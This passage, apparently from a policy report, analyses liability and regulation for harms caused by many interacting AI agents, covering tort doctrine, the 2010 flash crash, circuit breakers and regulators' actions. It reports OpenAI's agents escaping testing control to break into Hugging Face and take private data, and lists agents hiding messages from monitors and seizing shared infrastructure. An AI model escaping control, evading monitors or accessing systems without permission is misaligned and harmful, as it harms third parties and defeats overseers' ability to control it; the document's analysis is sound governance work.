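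Suppose a firm runs an agent that has a 3% chance each year of doing €10,000 of damage to strangers. A cap on the agent's requests costs €100 and cuts the chance to 1%. Hiring someone to watch the agent costs another €500 and removes the rest of the risk.

| | No precautions | Cap | Cap and human monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of precautions** | €0 | €100 | €600 |
| **Expected harm** | €300 | €100 | €0 |
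| **Firm's total cost under negligence** | €300 | €100 | €600 |
| **Firm's total cost under strict liability** | €300 | €200 | €600 |

The firm installs the cap but not the monitor under either rule. Under negligence, strangers bear the remaining €100 of expected harm. If the agent earns the firm €150 a year, the firm makes €50 and keeps running it, although the strangers lose more than the firm gains. Under strict liability, the firm would lose €50, so it would switch the agent off. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence affects how carefully people do something but has little effect on how much they do it. This matters for agents because a court can tell whether an agent had a cap much more easily than whether a firm should have been running 10,000 of them.

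Strict liability can make victims careless, since a website that gets compensation for every crash has less reason to protect itself. Courts usually deal with this by reducing the award when the victim was partly at fault.

### Whom to sue

A claimant might sue the developer that trained the model, the deployer that put the agent into use, or the user who gave it instructions, though one company can be all three.

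| Route | Likely defendant | What the claimant must usually show |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | The user or deployer whose agent made the deal | A binding deal and a breach |
| **Agency law** | The deployer | That the agent's acts count as the deployer's own |
| **Negligence** | The deployer, sometimes the developer | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm |
| **Product liability** | The developer | A defect that caused injury or damaged property |

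Contract law is the most settled route. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, one company's program had sold cryptocurrency to other users of an exchange at about 250 times the market price, without a human making the decision. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the court held that this was a breach of contract. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote the program. This test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a person who sets up a language-model agent does not know in the same way what it will offer.

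Companies are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, but it resembled a contract claim because Moffatt had dealt directly with the airline. Contract law does not help a resident whose street fills with trucks, because she has no contract with anyone involved.

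Agency law would make claims by such outsiders easier if AI agents counted as employees. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work, as they are for price-fixing, but only if the employee committed a wrong, which software can't do in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, likewise notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and that it is difficult to hold a company's founder vicariously liable (liable for someone else's wrong) when the agents acted autonomously.

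Courts have also applied agency law to the company behind the software. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, but did not decide whether it had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, applicants whom the same system rejects everywhere could sue its vendor instead of suing each employer.

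Negligence is the natural claim for a stranger harmed by AI agents. Under California's general rule, as summarised in the Legislature's *AB 316* analysis, everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The deployer is the usual defendant because it decides what an agent can access and who watches it. An American court applied the same reasoning to automation in *Brouse v. United States* (1949). An army plane on autopilot had hit a light aircraft, and the court held the government liable because the pilot should still have kept a lookout.

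But negligence law often excludes purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A shop that loses a day's sales because strangers' agents overloaded its booking service could lose in court for the same reason.

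Product liability focuses on the developer. In 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, and the inattentive driver the rest. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. American courts have not settled whether chatbot software is a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) examines that question through *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. In 2025 the judge allowed product claims about the app's design to proceed, and the parties later settled. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court is coordinating twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. All of these cases concern one system and the person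 using it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In deciding whether a product was defective, the court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A model that works safely alone but goes wrong among other agents could therefore be defective, so the directive comes close to recognising a multi-agent problem.

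The directive covers far fewer kinds of loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or destroyed data. They can't claim for property or data used only for work. The directive would cover an agent that deletes someone's family photos, but not one that overcharges its user, rejects her loan application or crashes her employer's website. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

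### When no single agent made a difference

Suppose a service fails once it receives 80 requests at the same time, and 100 agents with different owners send one each. The failure costs the service's owner €100,000. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the "but for" test. If any one agent had held back, the other 99 requests would still have made the service fail. Under this test, then, none of the 100 owners caused the failure, although any 21 of the agents could have prevented it by holding back.

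If two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally hold both people responsible. The overload is harder because no single request would have been enough to cause it. A test proposed by the legal theorist Richard Wright in 1985 handles both cases. It treats an act as a cause if the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any one request together with 79 others would be enough to crash the service, but the 79 alone would not, so the test counts all 100 requests as causes.

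The UK Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in a 2021 case about insurance for businesses that closed during the pandemic. It imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, and said it would be absurd to conclude that nobody had caused the fall. It held that each case of COVID-19 could likewise be a cause of the national lockdown. The court was interpreting insurance contracts, so the ruling doesn't settle what people owe strangers they harm through carelessness.

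The choice of test affects what the agents' owners would do. Suppose each request is worth €10 to its sender and those who contributed to a failure split the loss equally. With 100 senders, each owes €1,000, so any of them would do better not to send. This remains true until only 79 senders are left, at which point the service works. An 80th sender would crash it and owe €1,250 to gain €10. Under the but-for test, all 100 can send their requests and owe nothing.

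This calculation optimistically assumes that each owner expects a claim, but a victim would spend more than €1,000 on lawyers to recover €1,000 from a stranger. Joint and several liability helps by letting the victim collect the whole loss from any one contributor, who must then pursue the others for their shares. Courts use it when the harm can't be divided or the wrongdoers acted together, though many American states have restricted it. The victim would choose the richest defendant, so a large company that sent one request could end up paying for the other 99.

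Market-share liability avoids this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said she had developed a tumour because her mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify which had supplied her mother. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each liable in proportion to its market share. On the same principle, a developer whose model ran 60 of the 100 agents would owe €60,000.

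The analogy is imperfect because one unknown company had supplied the harmful pills in *Sindell*, whereas every agent contributed to the overload. The service's logs may also record who sent each request, in which case a court could divide the loss by number of requests without any special rule. Dividing the loss by market share would be more useful when an agent did the damage and left no trace of which model it ran on. Even then, most courts have limited the doctrine to nearly identical products, and two companies' models may differ greatly in how often they cause harm.

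Even after proving that every request was a cause, the claimant must still show that somebody was careless, and sending one request isn't careless. A court might, however, consider what would happen if everybody did the same. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge ordered a price-comparison company to stop its programs from searching eBay about 100,000 times a day. Those searches made up no more than about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge reasoned that allowing them would encourage others to do the same until the site suffered. In 2003, however, California's Supreme Court required actual or threatened harm to the computer system itself in such cases. eBay was also seeking an order against one persistent company, not compensation from many senders. The easiest precaution may also be for the service to cap requests, and a court could reduce the award if the owner had neglected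 to do so.

Correlated behaviour can make a claim easier. If all 100 agents flooded the service because of one flaw in a shared model, the failure would not have happened without the flaw, and the victim could sue the developer alone. A court also doesn't have to decide which agents caused the harm when one company runs them all. For example, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI.

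### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, has not sued. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive instead asked OpenAI for money and the release of the agents' records. The victim of an externality may have reasons not to go to court, and others have stepped in.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and wants a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. The loss LASST claims is the "dozens of hours" its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff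 time as enough of a loss for a doctors' association to sue. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that LASST also calls it an unfair business practice for OpenAI to externalise the harm from its unsafe decisions. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

The State of California filed a larger case on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state argues that businesses and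 the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is also the argument for making polluters pay.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to be ordered to stop the practices, remove the danger, repay money improperly obtained and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

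The size of those penalties depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation by both defendants, the total is $400,000, and if each of 700 agents counts, it is $3.5 million. Neither amount would change the behaviour of a company of OpenAI's size. The deception claim could cost much more, because courts can count misleading messages separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

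Public nuisance law is useful when many parties contributed to a harm. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, without requiring proof of whose paint was in which house. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers because it did not want the doctrine used to regulate the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's conduct arguably fits the doctrine more easily, since the state is complaining about dangerous tests rather than a product the company sold.

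OpenAI has said publicly that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak answer to negligence, because a whole industry can be careless, but the new safeguards could persuade a judge that less remains to be fixed. The case is at its earliest stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

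OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the agents acted alone. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The section does not create strict liability. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that others share the fault. In the case of the 100 agents, every owner could still argue that the service would have failed anyway.

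### Risky agents without intentions

Liability under some laws also depends on what the defendant knew or intended. The computer crime law that LASST relies on applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and the main federal hacking law mostly requires intent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the federal law when the intruder is an autonomous agent. LASST addresses this problem by alleging that OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". California's allegation that OpenAI learned of the attack only afterwards makes actual knowledge harder to prove, but it supports a claim that the company failed to watch its agents.

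In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law can judge AI systems' behaviour by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, without settling whether the systems have intentions. In their view, it can hold the people and companies that design and use these systems responsible. They add that a firm should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. Under an objective standard, a court could treat 30 requests a second as unreasonable without asking what the agent was trying to do.

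The approach works best where the law already relies on objective standards, as in negligence and product liability. For wrongs that normally require intent, such as fraud, it could make firms pay for an agent's honest mistake. It also requires a standard for how a reasonable agent behaves. In the overload case, reasonable behavior depends on how many other agents are active, which a deployer may be unable to know.

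### Defendants who cannot pay or be found

A judgment is worth little against a firm that can't pay it. Suppose a company has assets of €1 million and runs agents with a 1% chance of causing €50 million of harm. A €100,000 precaution would halve that chance and prevent €250,000 of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than its €1 million, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only €5,000, and the company doesn't take it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because the company still can't pay more than it owns.

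Compulsory insurance can make someone pay for harm done by many agents. An insurer covering the full €50 million would charge at least the expected harm of €500,000, and could offer a discount of €250,000 to a company that took the precaution. Many countries already require insurance for cars, and the United States requires it for nuclear plants. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims of a crash directly and can then seek the money from the manufacturer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil recommends compulsory insurance for risky AI systems. For disasters too large to insure, he proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

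Insurance depends on insurers being able to tell careful companies from careless ones, and on losses not all happening at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim, can expect to pay about €100 million a year, usually within €20 million either way, if the claims are independent. If all the policyholders use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing €10 billion. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to business policies. A government could act as insurer of last resort, but taxpayers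 would then bear part of the cost that liability is supposed to put back on the companies.

None of this helps a victim who can't find the defendant. Someone can run a freely downloadable model on a rented server under a false name, and is unlikely to insure it. The victim might sue the developer instead, but the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a developer outside the EU could argue that the user had removed the model's safeguards. Proposals to register agents aim to tie each one to a person or company that a court can reach.

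## What can regulators do before harm occurs?

A company with few assets may not spend €100,000 on a precaution that would prevent €250,000 of expected harm, even if it could be sued for that harm. A regulator could require the precaution before the company runs any agents, without anyone having to find a defendant or prove which agent did the damage.

The regulator would have to know that the precaution was worth its cost. If it cost €300,000, requiring it would waste €50,000. Shavell, who described the judgment-proof problem, argued in 1984 that courts have the advantage when firms understand their own risks better than officials do, and that regulators have the advantage when firms couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. The case for courts and the case for regulators both apply to AI agents, which is a reason to use regulation and liability together.

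### Powers that courts lack

Courts can order a company to hand over documents or stop doing something, but only after somebody brings a case. Regulators can often demand information even when they don't suspect wrongdoing. They can also set standards in advance, as banking regulators do when they tell banks how much capital to hold, and test products before sale, as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

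Testing is harder when the danger comes from how agents interact. With 100 different agents on the market, there are 4,950 pairs to test and 161,700 groups of three, and companies may update their agents before anyone finishes the tests. Regulators therefore also need a way to halt activity once something goes wrong. Financial regulators have the most experience with such halts, because trading programs have interacted badly for decades.

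### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the main US share indexes were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 pm, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs, which hold contracts only briefly, bought many of them and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

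This raised the trading volume, which made the first program sell faster. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If they pass the same contracts around until the count reaches 50,000, it means selling 4,500, although no new buyers have appeared. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts by methods that also depended on price and time, but on 6 May selling that many took about 20 minutes.

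Other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms' systems then automatically paused trading so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

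Prices stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover.

Experts still disagree about the causes. In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. The official report had not mentioned him. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse, even though they were trading much as they usually did.

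### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The United States had one for the whole market in 2010, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it. Regulators and exchanges then introduced tighter rules:

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| **Limits for each share** | Exchanges block trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% for large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. |
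| **Limits for the whole market** | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. |
| **Pre-trade checks** | Brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange, and reject those that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. |

Since 2018, EU rules have also required firms to test their trading algorithms and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

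The benefit of these rules is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a crash without them. The market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A financial industry working group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before a halt, though the group's members included the exchanges that run the system.

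Badly designed circuit breakers can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on its first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Because the two limits were so close, anyone who had seen the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

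Circuit breakers can also interact with one another. On 24 August 2015, the price limits for individual securities caused 1,278 trading halts in 471 US shares and funds. Dealers struggled to value a fund when they couldn't trade the shares it held, so some funds fell much further than their holdings did.

Pre-trade checks have a mixed record too. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's checks blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader was able to dismiss the warnings without reading them all. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell briefly in several European countries. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

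### What exchanges have that other markets lack

Circuit breakers work only if somebody can stop everyone at once. Share trades pass through a limited number of exchanges that follow common rules, and traders reach those exchanges through licensed brokers who know their customers. But two shops' pricing agents may run on different companies' computers and communicate by email, so no single operator can stop both.

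Exchanges can also cancel trades, and a pause of a few seconds harms investors very little. Stopping agents that run a hospital's supply system could do much more harm, and nobody can undo the disclosure of private data.

A circuit breaker also needs a trigger. A crash produces a sudden change in price, which software can detect without knowing what the right price is. A successful cartel keeps prices steady, so the same rule would never stop it. The rule wouldn't detect an unfair bargain between two people either. Of the problems in earlier sections, the overloaded job queue is the best suited to a circuit breaker, because its operator can count requests and block agents that send too many.

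### Advice for companies that use agents

No regulator has this kind of control over AI agents in general. So far, most have explained how existing rules apply to agents. In March 2026 the CMA, which also enforces UK consumer law, published *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It discusses whether an agent will be a "faithful servant" to its user or steer them towards products that earn its provider more money. It also covers errors, bias, over-reliance and the difficulty of switching providers. All of these problems can arise with only one agent.

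The exception is what the CMA calls "agentic collusion", in which pricing agents weaken competition by reacting to one another. The CMA tells firms to test and monitor their agents, and says that firms remain responsible for the resulting prices. In separate advice, it suggests explicitly instructing pricing agents not to collude and testing how they respond to differently worded prompts. This seems sensible, since small changes in wording changed prices a lot in Fish and colleagues' experiments. But a firm can test only its own agent, and the price also depends on its rivals' agents.

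The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including those that use algorithms. A reward can work when an employee knows about a cartel, but it won't help if two programs have settled on a high price without anyone noticing. The CMA is therefore also using AI to screen markets for signs of algorithmic collusion. It treats the results as leads for an investigation rather than proof.

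A single agent can also fall under several regulators. The CMA works with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a retailer's assistant that recommends products, offers store credit, searches other websites and uses customers' purchase histories. All four regulators could have authority over it. According to Rijo's *DRCF* (2026), the forum has no power to break a deadlock between them.

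The paper acknowledges that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent looks harmless. But it leaves out wider social and environmental effects, which include many externalities, because they fall outside the four regulators' remits.

Regulators also have trouble learning about new agents before companies release them. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. It complained that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore adds that no senior figure in the UK government has said how public services will deal with such agents. A week later, the FCA set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It wants agents to have clear limits (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control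 is vital for agentic AI*).

### Three levels of control

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), commissioned by the Australian government and written by researchers at the Gradient Institute, is the most direct treatment of multi-agent problems. It distinguishes three situations by who can set the rules. The examples here are illustrative.

| Situation | Who can set the rules | Example |
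|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance** | One organisation controls every agent | A company's own team of coding agents |
| **Federated governance** | Several organisations accept shared rules | Traders' programs on a stock exchange |
| **Open environment** | No central authority | Agents from many companies using the public internet |

Possible failures include agents hiding messages from their monitors, acting faster than humans can review, and taking over shared infrastructure as a group. A company that owns all the agents can require human approval for risky actions or shut the whole system down. In a shared marketplace, a company needs other companies to agree to the controls. On the open internet, it depends on public infrastructure, such as standards for identifying agents, much of which does not exist yet.

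This helps explain why advice to individual companies has limited effect. But a company that has control may not use it well. OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face and did not stop them in time. The Gradient Institute researchers identify risks that no existing organisation is positioned to handle, but they make no policy recommendations, and the government has not adopted their work as policy.

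### Personalised prices and pay

US regulators have gone further in demanding information. On 28 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names them as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The FTC used a power that lets it study markets without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and it can ask a court to force companies to answer. The companies have 45 days to respond after receiving the order, so answers are due in mid-December at the earliest.

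The FTC wants to know whether companies use personal data to find the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Suppose a passenger would pay up to €20 for a ride and a driver would accept €8. The ride creates a gain of €12 for the passenger, driver and platform to share. A platform that knew both limits could charge €19.90 and pay €8.10, keeping €11.80. The passenger and driver would each still be €0.10 better off than without the ride, and neither could tell how little of the gain they had received.

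In August the FTC also proposed a policy under which a company that uses personal data to set individual prices may break the law if it doesn't clearly tell customers (Retail Consumer Products Law, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). New York already requires disclosure. Maryland has gone further and, since October, has banned food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to charge someone more (Skadden, *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026).

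Disclosure would help the passenger only if she could act on the information, such as by asking her agent to compare other platforms. It would not tell her what the driver would have accepted. It also wouldn't address the advantage of having a better bargaining agent, because such an agent can get a good price without personal data about the other side.

### Can systems that each comply break the EU AI Act together?

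The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest law on AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to hire people or assess credit. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

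Several of the postponed provisions mention interactions with other systems. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors arising from its "interaction with natural persons or other systems". Providers must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, which Article 3 defines to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. Article 72 requires them to monitor a system after its release and, where relevant, to include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems".

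Experts disagree about how well the EU's AI Act covers agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system and that the Act already addresses their risks in principle. It also argues that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace. The paper notes that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents.

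Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more critical in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved, and that agents make all of these assumptions less reliable. They also find that the Act does too little about unequal access to agents. In their view, dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay action. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment gives the AI Office a larger role. This may reduce delays.

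The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider what happens when it interacts with other systems. But each provider answers for its own system, and nobody has to check the combined result, such as who gets hired after several companies' agents have screened the applicants. Many agents also fall outside these duties. An ordinary shop's pricing agent is not on the high-risk list, so the Act leaves collusion between such agents mainly to competition law.

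Separate rules already apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". Under a voluntary code of practice, they should consider whether a model tends to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. That is the closest the EU comes to being able to halt agents that share a faulty model. But withdrawing one model would be a drastic response to a price cartel, and it would not help if the problem lay in how several models interacted.

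### Which regulator is responsible?

Competition authorities are clearly responsible for collusion, but their powers rarely cover high prices that sellers arrive at without contacting each other. The UK's market investigations are an exception.

Several regulators share responsibility for unfair allocation. Consumer regulators deal with misleading prices, data protection regulators with the use of personal information, financial regulators with loans and insurance, and equality bodies with discrimination. This division can help people because one regulator may act when another does not. But none of them is responsible for differences in bargaining power between agents, so a company could satisfy every regulator and still get much better deals than its customers because it has a stronger agent.

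No regulator has general responsibility for the externalities of AI agents, but existing authorities cover some of them, especially when the harm is physical. A city council can ban trucks from a residential street whether or not an AI agent chose the route, and an environmental agency can limit a factory's pollution in the same way. Coverage is weaker online. If job applicants' agents send employers more applications than they can handle, or thousands of agents from different companies slow down a website, there may be no authority responsible for reducing the total.

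## Why might existing institutions not be enough?

In 2020 Critch argued that once AI became very powerful, it would not be enough to make an existing authority responsible for harms that no authority currently handles. He made the argument in a survey that scored ten areas of AI research by how much they might help humanity survive.

Critch expected that companies able to build powerful AI that serves its user well would be under pressure to sell it, so many people and firms would have it. Their systems would make the economy much harder to understand, and events would move too fast for people to monitor, so other algorithms would have to hold these systems to account unless people agreed to slow down. He did not think current legal norms were developed enough to keep such an economy stable. He added that courts find it easier to punish harm when one party is responsible.

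Critch still thought existing law was much better than the replacements that many computer scientists propose. He wanted more work on computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one decision. He opposed leaving the problem to future AI systems because people would be less able to check the answers.

Christiano, who disputed Critch's production-web story the following year, asked in a comment what would happen once courts and regulators used AI too. He agreed that the legal system might fail if everyone became more capable while the law stayed the same, but he thought the natural response was to improve the law at the same pace. He suggested reforming institutions directly, which would mostly not look like AI research, and making AI better at tasks that help guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either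 job.

Critch replied that giving everyone a more loyal and capable system does not make a society healthier. He wanted systems that outsiders can inspect and recognise as fair. Another commenter thought research on how AI systems interact might reveal dangers that call for a specific new rule. The later pricing experiments support that view, since ordinary improvements in government would not have revealed that two prompts with the same goal can lead to very different prices.

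Both men expected institutions to need AI, so they mainly disagreed about what to work on and whether institutions could keep up. Slow courts, undetected cartels, poorly informed regulators and national borders are already problems with today's agents. The worry that institutions will stop depending on people is about far more capable AI.

### Slow courts and fast agents

The RealPage case took 21 months from the Justice Department's lawsuit to the approval of the settlement, enough time for a program that reprices every hour to set about 15,000 prices. Legislation can take even longer, and the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems will start more than three years after its adoption. Models change much faster. In Andon Labs' vending-machine games, the July models formed cartels and the September models did not. Legislators could easily write a rule for behaviour that has changed before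 the rule applies.

A court can protect customers from a cartel even if its judgment comes thousands of price changes later, as long as the sellers expect to repay what they overcharged plus a penalty. Delay matters more when money can't undo the harm, as with the private data that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face.

Some rules also work as fast as the agents. During the flash crash, software paused futures trading for five seconds without waiting for an official. Investigations can speed up too, as Christiano's argument suggests. METR used AI agents to analyse most of the records of the Hugging Face attack, which included more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading that many at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person 146 working days. But the AI agents made some errors, and investigators can correct only the errors they notice. Critch gave this reason for not leaving the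 hard questions to AI.

Today's agents outpace people in narrow areas such as pricing, trading and cyberattacks. Critch fears that a whole economy could move too fast for people to follow, but that would require much more capable systems.

### Catching one cartel in three

Fines and damages deter a cartel only if its members expect to pay them. Suppose a cartel gains *G* from high prices and has to pay *m* times that amount if its customers sue and win. If the chance of this is *p*, the cartel can expect to pay *p* × *m* × *G*, so it does not profit on average when

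*p* × *m* ≥ 1.

American antitrust law sets damages at three times the overcharge. If the overcharge equals the cartel's gain, damages deter collusion only when customers detect and successfully sue at least one cartel in three. If they succeed against only one in four, a cartel that gains €1 million can expect to pay €750,000 in damages and keep €250,000 on average.

Customers must discover the cartel and win in court. If half of all cartels come to light and customers win half of those cases, *p*, the chance that customers do both, is only one quarter. Delay also raises the chance needed to deter a cartel, because American courts rarely award interest for the years before a judgment. At a discount rate of 5% a year, damages of three times the gain, paid four years later, are worth about 2.5 times the gain today, so the chance needed rises from 33% to 41%.

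It is hard to say whether human cartels face odds this high. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that US authorities had at most a 13–17% chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in a given year. At 15% a year, they would catch 56% of cartels that last five years. But the estimate came from cartels that the authorities eventually caught. If just as many cartels are never caught, the share caught falls to 28%.

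Customers also tend to recover much less than three times their loss. John Connor and Robert Lande (2015) studied 71 cartels and found that the median settlement was 37% of what customers had overpaid. A cartel that expected to pay only that much would profit even if it were certain to lose the lawsuit, so deterrence also relies on fines and prison sentences.

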